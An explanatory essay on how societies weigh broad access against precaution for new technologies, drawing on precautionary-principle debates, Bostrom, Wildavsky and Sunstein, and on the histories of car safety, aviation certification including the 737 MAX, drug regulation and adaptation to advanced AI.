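# How societies adapt to powerful new technologies: broad access and precaution, from cars to frontier AI

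## What access and precaution mean, and the case for each

A society that acquires a powerful new technology has to decide how soon people may use it, and how many. Suppose a new heart drug has done well in trials on two thousand patients. A side effect that occurs in one patient in twenty thousand would probably not have shown up yet. The regulator can let doctors prescribe the drug now and watch what happens, or ask for a larger trial that takes three more years. If the drug is dangerous, early release kills patients who would otherwise have lived, but if it works, patients it could have saved die during the three years of waiting.

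People who would release the drug now take an access-based approach. They let many people use a technology early and manage the harms through feedback, defences, liability and correction. People who would wait take a precautionary approach, restricting or delaying a technology until there is evidence that its risks are acceptable. Both groups rely on some adaptation, meaning changes in behaviour, institutions or defences that reduce the harm from a capability people already have. Speed limits, for example, are an adaptation to the car. The two groups disagree about how reliably adaptation arrives in time, and especially about irreversible harm, which continues or cannot be repaired even after a maker or a government withdraws the technology.

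### Two versions of precaution

The precautionary principle came into English from German environmental policy of the 1970s, when lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests and seas before scientists had settled the matter. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States agreed that where "there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ...".

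Principle 15 is a modest rule that takes away one excuse for doing nothing. A government that relies on it must still identify a serious or irreversible threat and choose a measure that is worth its cost. The principle does not require the maker of a product to prove anything.

Six years later, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, where they agreed on a much stronger statement. The statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". It doesn't require the harm to be serious or lasting, and it drops the condition about cost-effectiveness. It also places "the burden of proof" on "the proponent of an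 activity, rather than the public". The participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that when damage follows, the victims have the hard job of proving what caused it.

Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent, and a single laboratory study suggests that the solvent poisons fish. Under the Rio wording, a government may restrict the solvent without waiting for a second study if the threatened damage is serious and the restriction is cost-effective. Under the Wingspread wording, the first study is enough to require the factory to show that the solvent is harmless. No finite set of tests can prove this completely, so in practice the outcome depends on how much evidence the regulator will accept.

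### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Environmental precaution developed in response to pollutants. The strongest argument for restriction, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), concerns whole civilisations. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

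A thought experiment shows what a black ball might look like. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapon. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to build one. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would soon make the same discovery. Banning the materials would mean banning glass. Sooner or later, people driven by hatred, greed or delusion would begin destroying cities. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which in a world of eight billion is more than 8,000 people. Society could not learn to manage the weapon by trial and error, because each error would destroy a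 city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a world where states have limited power to stop individuals before they act, where no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and where people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. It could come from mass access to a weapon, from a technology that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or from a profitable activity whose small harms add up, as greenhouse gas emissions do.

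Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident it is false. No invention has yet destroyed the civilisation that made it, but this does not settle the question. Bostrom attributes it to luck, while an optimist could attribute it to adaptation. One of Bostrom's examples is the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, which released fifteen megatons when scientists had calculated about six and at most eight. This error is a reason to fear hidden dangers, but also to doubt that experts can certify safety in advance.

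Bostrom does not want to halt technology in general either, since permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers or soon after them. But he concedes that this gains time without solving lasting vulnerabilities. A general safeguard against weapons anyone could make would require surveillance close enough to catch people as they begin preparing an attack, and he sketches a society in which everyone wears a neckband with cameras and microphones. So the strongest argument for restriction, taken to its conclusion, leads to measures far more restrictive than keeping a product off the market.

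### The case for learning by use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the most developed case for broad access in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Its chapter "Anticipation Versus Resilience" distinguishes two strategies. Anticipation means that a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, as when it bans a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them how to bounce back. An industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is one source of it.

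On this argument, anticipation works only when the authority knows what will go wrong, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention is needed, and then acts on that knowledge. Wildavsky thought these conditions rare. Without that knowledge, the authority is guessing, and a wrong guess uses up money and effort that could have gone towards the danger that did arise. Resilience requires less foresight but more general resources, which a society can use on problems that nobody foresaw. *Risk and Safety*, an article by Aaron Wildavsky that Adam Wildavsky updated after Aaron's death in 1993, lists wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and organisational capacity as such resources.

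The argument's second strand is that the same activity often brings both danger and safety. Wildavsky's example is jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it for the rest of the week. Forbidding the run would remove a visible risk but raise the total. On this view, society also learns by exposing itself to danger in small doses. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes very large numbers of people making small forays, "interrogating the unknown", in which some are harmed and everyone else learns where the hazard lies.

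Wildavsky pointed to wealth and health as evidence. The article by the two Wildavskys records that American deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 22 in 2003, and that the rate of accidental death halved. Figures like these show that rich, technologically adventurous societies became safer, but not how much of the gain came from trial and error, since the same century brought sanitation, better food and a great deal of safety regulation. The economist Martin Katzman, reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, accepted the broad claim about wealth but doubted that it held at the margin, because Utah was poorer than Nevada and its people lived much longer.

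Two later writers turned this outlook into rules for policy. One of them, Max More, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction in *The Proactionary Principle*, which came out of a 2004 summit of technology enthusiasts. He asks decision-makers to count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, to treat natural and technological risks alike, and to discount a harm if people could feasibly adapt to it. A 2005 revision adds a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit a restriction once conditions may have changed. More gives priority to irreversible harms over passing ones, but he would consider a restriction only where the harm has "both significant probability and severity". This puts him at odds with Bostrom, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a global disaster is severe without being probable. More also tells decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest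 expected value, a rule that could weigh such a chance heavily, and he does not explain which instruction takes priority.

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that innovators should be free to experiment without official permission unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. His main example is the internet. Its commercial use was against the rules until about 1990, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over its predecessor, the ARPAnet, was "both anti-social and illegal". After the ban ended, email, web browsers and online commerce spread quickly, and only then could people see what the ban had prevented.

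The example fairly illustrates lost benefits, but it is less relevant to dangerous technologies, because the harms officials feared from commercial email were mild and easy to correct. Thierer's position is also milder than the slogan. In a later Technology Liberation Front post, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he observes that most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate", and that they rarely call for abolishing any law or agency. A government applying the Rio wording and an innovator applying Thierer's rule may disagree little about most products. They disagree when the harm would be serious and the evidence is thin, since Thierer wants a compelling case for restriction, while the Rio signatories held that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay protective measures.

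### Sunstein's objection, and the reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the Rio wording as a sensible, weak version of the principle, but he objects to the strong version, such as Wingspread's. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Long testing of medicines, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal, which pollutes and contributes to global warming.

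Sunstein illustrates this with arsenic in American drinking water. Tightening the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save more than 100 lives annually, or as few as six. But expensive rules lower incomes, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ran from $7 million to $50 million, which implies that the arsenic rule would itself cause between about four and nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for any of these estimates, and researchers dispute whether costly rules cause deaths in this way. But reasonable people believe they do, and the strong version of the precautionary principle requires only a plausible risk, so it would require a government both to adopt the rule and to reject it. In a longer article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) concludes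 that the strong version should be abandoned because "it leads in no direction at all".

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance partly for psychological reasons. People mind a loss more than a missed gain, and they notice the risk under debate but overlook the risks of the alternative.

Defenders of precaution can reasonably reply that the principle should cover only catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein describes this limit as a sensible refashioning, so long as regulators still weigh the other risks. The narrower principle gives regulators guidance when only one option could lead to disaster. If releasing an engineered microbe might start a pandemic, and holding it back would merely delay a cheaper detergent, a regulator following the principle would hold it back. The principle doesn't help when both options could lead to disaster, as with nuclear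 power, where opponents can cite a reactor accident and supporters can cite climate change. The Wingspread participants asked for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action, but offered no rule for choosing among alternatives that each raise a threat.

The word "irreversible" also needs care, because the death of a patient waiting for a heart drug is irreversible too. A defender of the narrowed principle has to mean harm that a society cannot recover from, or cannot stop once it has begun, and then has to justify ranking that harm above a larger number of separate deaths. The scale of the possible loss can justify that ranking, but irreversibility alone cannot.

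### What trial and error takes for granted

People can learn from mistakes only if someone survives and the damage stays small enough for the system to recover. Wildavsky recognized this a decade before the book, when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". He and Bostrom therefore disagree about how many technologies are like that, and whether anyone can identify them beforehand.

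People must also notice the error and trace it to its cause. A bridge collapse is hard to miss, but a chemical that raises the rate of a common cancer twenty years after exposure shows up only as a slight increase in the statistics. The trials must also be separate. When a few thousand people try something risky, each in their own way, others can watch and avoid the worst results. But if everyone adopts the same thing in the same year, a hidden flaw affects them all before anyone discovers it.

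The British writer David Collingridge described the resulting problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily because few people depend on it. But nobody yet knows what harm it will do, so there is little basis for choosing one change over another. Evidence accumulates as use spreads, but over the same years firms build factories, workers train, customers form habits, and other products come to rely on the technology. By the time the harm is clear, changing course is slow, expensive and politically painful.

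CFCs followed this path. Manufacturers began selling these chemicals around 1930 as safe refrigerants, replacing gases that could poison people or burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By then refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world depended on them, and governments did not agree to cut production until 1987. The cuts worked because substitutes existed or could be developed, but the ozone layer still needs decades to recover.

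A society that takes precautions acts before it knows a technology's effects, while one that allows broad access learns the effects first and accepts the burden of correcting problems late. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose effects people can detect quickly and whose course they can change cheaply. Early use of such technologies lets people learn about their effects while keeping the harm and expense tolerable. Economists have built formal models of this tradeoff between delay and learning.

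### Adaptation as a plan

If a capability is going to spread anyway, society has to work out how to live with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to harm into five steps, which also fit other technologies: someone develops the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm results, and wider damage follows. Restriction acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the last three.

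Their running example is a criminal who uses an AI model to write personalised phishing emails, which trick staff into letting an intruder into a company's systems. Avoidance makes this use harder or less attractive. The company can keep staff names and contact details private, and the state can make punishment likely. Defence makes the emails less likely to succeed once they arrive, through staff training, software that flags suspicious messages, and rules that let only a few people open sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. Remedy reduces the harm after the intruder gets in. For example, if the intruder plans to sell an arms manufacturer's designs, the company can plant false documents on its servers to make the stolen files less useful to the buyer.

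Bernardi and colleagues describe choosing such measures as a repeating three-step cycle. People identify, forecast and assess the risks, then find and compare possible responses, and finally put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. In this account, resilience is a society's capacity to keep the cycle running. Wildavsky used the word for coping with dangers after they appear. Here it also covers forecasting them, so it includes much of what he called anticipation.

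Their case for adaptation is that restrictions weaken over time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government would have to police ever smaller developers. Users also get around safeguards or remove them. Filtering out virology to keep it from terrorists also prevents students from learning it.

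But they do not present adaptation as a substitute for restriction. Their framework sorts possible measures without testing them, and they don't claim that any particular one would succeed. They warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some harms do permanent damage if left unchecked even for a while. Smoking is a far simpler problem, yet it took decades to reduce after its dangers were widely understood. Among other measures, they recommend staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps to give society time to prepare, though this kind of restriction is worthwhile only if someone uses that time.

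### Four questions for any case

Two questions about a technology's harm are how quickly it became visible and whether anyone could undo it. Speed matters because broad access depends on quick, clear feedback, which is missing when a harm takes twenty years to appear or people cannot trace it to its source. A harm could be undone if withdrawing the technology stopped the damage and the victims or the system recovered. In that case, a long delay before discovery matters much less.

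Holbrook and Briggle (2013) suggest in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people demand before acting probably depends on how the consequences would affect them. Fossil fuel companies, for example, gain from producing sooner and do not carry the full burden of the pollution, while people worried about their water would rather wait. "Society learned" can therefore mean that some people learned from other people's injuries. Katzman similarly criticized Wildavsky for his hostility to injury lawsuits, which are one of the main ways of spreading the cost of an accident beyond its victims.

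The last question, what people lost because of the restriction, is the hardest to answer because these losses leave so little trace. Patients injured by a heart drug can be identified, but those who died before it went on sale are recorded as ordinary deaths from heart disease. To count such deaths, researchers need a comparison, such as a country that approved the same drug some years earlier.

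## Cars and airliners: learning from accidents

Cars and airliners should suit learning by use better than most technologies. A crash happens at a known place and time and usually leaves wreckage that shows what went wrong, whereas a disease can take twenty years to appear in the statistics. Even a terrible crash leaves the rest of society able to correct the mistake.

The two technologies differed in who could use them. When Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, almost anyone with the money could buy one, many states did not require a driver's licence, and no authority examined the design. Flying was just as unrestricted for two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, until the Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the federal government to license pilots and certify aircraft. The young airline industry wanted the law because fear of flying kept people from buying tickets.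 Congress passed nothing comparable for cars until 1966.

### A century of road deaths

In 1923, the first year with an estimate of miles driven, 18.65 people died in motor vehicle crashes for every 100 million miles, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates a rate of 1.10 and 36,640 deaths for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The council, a non-profit organisation, counts about a tenth more deaths than the government does, but that difference is small compared with the fall of more than 90 per cent in the death rate. The rates for 1960 to 2011 below come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

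| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 18.65 | National Safety Council |
| 1960 | 5.06 | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 1970 | 4.74 | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 1980 | 3.35 | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 1990 | 2.08 | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 2000 | 1.53 | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 2011 | 1.10 | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
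| 2025 | 1.10 | NHTSA |

Driving became safer per mile, but more people died because Americans drove so much more. Road deaths per capita kept rising until 1937.

Several changes overlapped during the fall. Massachusetts and Missouri began requiring driver's licences in 1903, but Missouri did not test drivers until 1952, and South Dakota, the last state to require a licence, waited until 1954. From 1956 the federal government paid for most of the interstate highway network, which separates opposing traffic and has no crossroads. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader accused carmakers of neglecting known dangers, and the following year Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards, in force from 1968, covered seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash, and stronger door locks. Carmakers certify their own compliance, so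 they can sell a new model without waiting for government approval.

Rules against drinking and driving tightened later. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter. In 1984 Congress pushed the states to raise the drinking age to 21, and by 2004 every state had set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 per cent. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* reports that crashes involving alcohol still killed 14,219 people in 2019.

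### Counting the lives that safer cars saved

NHTSA has tried to work out how much of the fall came from the vehicles, using a method described in Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015). Researchers first estimate how well each safety feature works, for example by comparing deaths in a car model just before and just after its maker added the feature. Then they combine the estimates.

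If 1,000 drivers without belts died in head-on collisions between vehicles, all in cars built to the standard of 1960, collapsible steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Three-point belts would have prevented 42 per cent of the remaining deaths, leaving 510, and air bags a quarter of those, leaving 381. The model reverses this calculation to estimate that for every 381 belted drivers who died in recent cars with all three features, another 619 had similar collisions and lived.

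Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies together saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, put the total for 1968 to 2019 at over 860,000. They credit federal standards with 552,174 of these lives, or 64 per cent, and carmakers' voluntary adoption with the rest. But NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000. Simons and colleagues estimate that the technology cost about $1 trillion and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, most of which is the value they place on longer and healthier lives. They put the benefits at $3.7 trillion when counting only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work.

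These totals assume that people in safer cars drive as they would have driven in the old ones.

### Do drivers spend the extra safety?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel better protected by safety devices drive faster or take more chances. Engineering studies at the time implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices. Peltzman examined how deaths had varied with factors such as income, speed and alcohol consumption before the rules, and concluded that regulation had not reduced the total. He argued that fewer people died inside cars, but that riskier driving killed more pedestrians and caused more minor accidents.

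Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, compared it with studies of actual crashes, which found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices appeared to "swamp" it.

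The idea survived in a weaker form. Chirinko and Harper (1993) report in *Buckle up or slow down?* that drivers' responses weaken the effect of safety rules by an important but imprecisely estimated amount. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) pointed out that most of these tests used national or state figures. In their own study, riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early air bags and antilock brakes. This is plausible for antilock brakes, which a driver can feel working, but it need not apply to every device.

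Seat-belt laws give a cleaner test of whether belted drivers take more risks, because states passed them in different years. If they do, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen after each law. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant evidence of this. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Most of its calculations showed no change in deaths outside the car, but a few showed an increase.

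Researchers still disagree about how much seat belts help. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares studies based on crash tests and accident reports, which estimate that belts prevent 40 to 60 per cent of deaths, with studies of whole states, which find about 10 per cent. It attributes the gap to the first group's data. Police reports include only people who crashed, so they miss any effect of belts on how often people crash, and careful drivers are also more likely to buckle up. This criticism applies directly to NHTSA's estimates.

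Part of the gap, though, comes from comparing the effect of a belt law with the effect of wearing a belt. Suppose belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent, and a new law raises the share of people wearing them from 20 to 40 per cent. Out of every 100 people who would die if nobody wore a belt, 91 die before the law and 82 after it, so the law cuts deaths by only 10 per cent. This difference doesn't explain the whole gap, because Cohen and Einav estimated the effect of wearing belts and still got a significantly smaller figure than NHTSA's. The agency's totals are probably too high, though nobody has established by how much, but Peltzman's claim that the rules saved nobody has not held up.

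### Use, rules and the delay between them

The death rate per mile fell by nearly three quarters between 1923 and 1960, before any federal standard for car design. Maheshri and Winston describe a steady fall of about 3 per cent a year from 1920 to 2010, with no clear change at the 1966 law. Supporters of broad access can fairly cite the early decades, when drivers gained experience, carmakers improved brakes and tyres, and towns learned to manage traffic. But rules contributed too, since states were licensing drivers and setting speed limits. The rate had also stopped falling just before Congress acted, and in 1965 it was 5.30 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, higher than in 1960.

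For the later period, NHTSA's figures can be used to roughly separate the effect of safer vehicles and belts from that of other changes. Kahane calculates that safer vehicles and greater belt use prevented 55 per cent of potential occupant deaths in 2011. A reduction of that size would have cut the 1960 death rate of 5.06 to about 2.3. The actual rate in 2011 was 1.10, so everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving and faster medical care, must have halved it again. This estimate is crude because the 55 per cent covers only people inside cars and light trucks, and that figure would be lower if NHTSA has overestimated how well belts work.

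Seat belts also show how slowly people can act on a clear lesson. Federal rules required them in new cars from 1968, but only 19 per cent of people wore them in 1985, when New York became the first state to require people to do so. By 1995 every state but New Hampshire had such a law, and use had reached 68 per cent. Kahane estimates that the number of lives saved each year by vehicle technology more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, as the laws spread.

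Nearly 600,000 people died in American cars and light trucks from 1968 to 1984. If seat belts would have saved only a tenth of them, the low figure from the state studies, then about 60,000 people died because of the delay in widespread belt use. On the crash-based figures, the number is more than 200,000. People already knew that belts save lives, but use was delayed because drivers found belts a nuisance and legislators were reluctant to require them to buckle up.

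Maheshri and Winston think laws requiring people to wear seat belts came too early. Nearly two thirds of the public opposed such laws in a 1984 Gallup poll, and the two economists argue that for many motorists the time and bother of buckling up outweighed a benefit that officials had exaggerated. This inconvenience was real, and the official accounts leave it out. It seems to have faded as people got used to belts, since about 92 per cent now wear them and Maheshri and Winston see little sign that many still mind.

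Safety rules could also cause harm. Early federal rules required air bags strong enough to protect an unbelted adult man. Between 1990 and 2008, the force of inflating air bags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. NHTSA began allowing gentler air bags in 1997, after early deaths had exposed the problem.

### How aviation turns a crash into a rule

Before an airline can fly a new model of aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which regulations apply, and the manufacturer then shows that the design complies through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. The factory, each finished aircraft, the airline and the pilots need separate approvals. Some people want to regulate AI models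 in a similar way.

To certify an airliner, regulators require that any system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure. Engineers derived the figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one in every ten million hours. Engineers assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by a hundred to get one in a billion hours for each.

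Certification still misses some flaws, but investigators can find them after an accident, as they did with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. A Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba in January 1954, killing 35 people. The airline stopped its Comet flights, modified the aircraft against every cause its engineers could think of, and resumed service in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. British investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of an opening because the metal had fatigued far sooner than its designers had calculated. Regulators tightened the metal fatigue requirements for later airliners, including those of de Havilland's competitors.

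International rules have separated accident investigation from punishment since 1951, stating that its sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Since 1975 it has been fully independent of the department that includes the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA freely. The board recommends changes to the FAA. If the FAA agrees that a design is unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legal order that every operator of that model must follow, not only the airline that had the accident.

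Aviation also collects reports of near misses, because accident investigations cover only the accidents that happen. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

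The FAA responded in 1976 by setting up a confidential reporting system that NASA runs. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Drivers have no similar system, and a motorist who nearly hits a child at a badly designed junction usually tells nobody who could change it.

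### The 737 MAX

The system failed at several points with Boeing's 737 MAX. In 2017 the FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to the original 737 design, certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose back down by moving part of the tail.

MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, and it could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor's reading stayed wrong. In its safety analysis, Boeing classified a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. MCAS therefore did not have to meet the stricter requirements for catastrophic failures. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and key FAA staff did not know that Boeing had made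 the software more powerful during development. The FAA also accepted Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The crew fought it until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157.

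China grounded the aircraft the next day and other countries followed. The FAA had designed much of the system that other regulators copied, but it grounded the MAX only on 13 March, after most of them, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised software compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower the pilots, who now train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose such systems to the FAA and tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work.

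Investigators identified the software as a likely cause within weeks of the first crash, so the 157 later deaths came from a decision to keep flying during the repair. Hundreds of MAX aircraft had the same flaw, so they were not the separate trials that learning from mistakes requires. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, but nobody died for lack of a MAX, since airlines could fly older models. Even after the new rules, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, though everyone survived. Workers had left out the panel's bolts, a factory error that approval of the design could not catch.

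### What the falls owe to use and to rules

Flying became safer even faster than driving. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airline passengers' worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Large accidents are rare, so a single one can change such figures considerably. An Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people, more than either MAX crash.

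Nobody can divide this fall neatly between use and rules, because accidents prompted many of the rules. Engines and navigation equipment improved as airlines used them, and would have improved under looser regulation too. But Barnett and Reig Torra also found that passengers in the group of countries with the weakest safety records faced more than thirty times the risk of those in the group with the strongest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft models, so the difference must lie largely in training, maintenance and supervision.

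By Boeing's count, crashes have killed about 30,000 people aboard Western-built commercial jets since 1959, fewer than died on American roads in 2025. Not all of aviation's methods would have worked for cars, because people drive far more often than they fly and 238 million licensed drivers are harder to supervise than professional pilots. But some would have worked, such as requiring a design to pass inspection before sale, or making every carmaker fix a fault revealed by one company's crashes.

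## Medicines: proof before sale

Nobody may sell a new prescription drug in the United States until its maker has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its dangers. Most rich countries have similar rules. This is the strictest routine form of precaution. It covers every new drug, whether or not anyone has a reason to fear it, and puts the burden of proof on the maker, as the Wingspread participants wanted. Unlike the load on a new wing, the effects of a new drug on the human body cannot all be calculated in advance. Somebody has to take it first, and regulations specify who, how many people and under what supervision.

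### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Since 1938, American companies had needed to show that new drugs were safe. The year before, a manufacturer had killed more than 100 people by dissolving an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent. But a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object to its application within 60 days, and it did not have to show that the drug worked.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, advertised it as completely safe until the authorities banned it in November 1961. When taken early in pregnancy, it stopped the embryo's limbs from developing properly. Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the drug to the injuries at the end of 1961, after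 about 10,000 affected children had been born. It took four years to find the cause even though the injuries were so unusual that doctors could hardly mistake them for anything else.

Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin, and a British doctor's report of nerve damage in long-term users increased her doubts. She kept asking for more data, which restarted the review period each time, and the application was still pending when news of birth defects arrived from Germany. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant. He counts ten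 deformed babies, and the FDA later put the figure at 17.

The testing of the time probably would not have caught the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out that pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, can take thalidomide without bearing deformed young. Companies also rarely tested drugs on pregnant women. Kelsey protected Americans mainly by waiting while people in other countries took the drug. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned of the danger that way.

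Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for more than two years to pass a law against overpriced and useless drugs, but Congress had shown little interest. After thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They also needed the FDA's permission and the patients' consent before testing drugs on people. Drugs were no longer approved automatically when the 60-day deadline passed.

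Today a company starts with laboratory and animal tests. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, they give it to as many as a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they randomly assign several hundred to several thousand patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by chance, so a gap in results too large for chance to explain is evidence about the drug. The FDA then reviews the results. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

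### Two kinds of error

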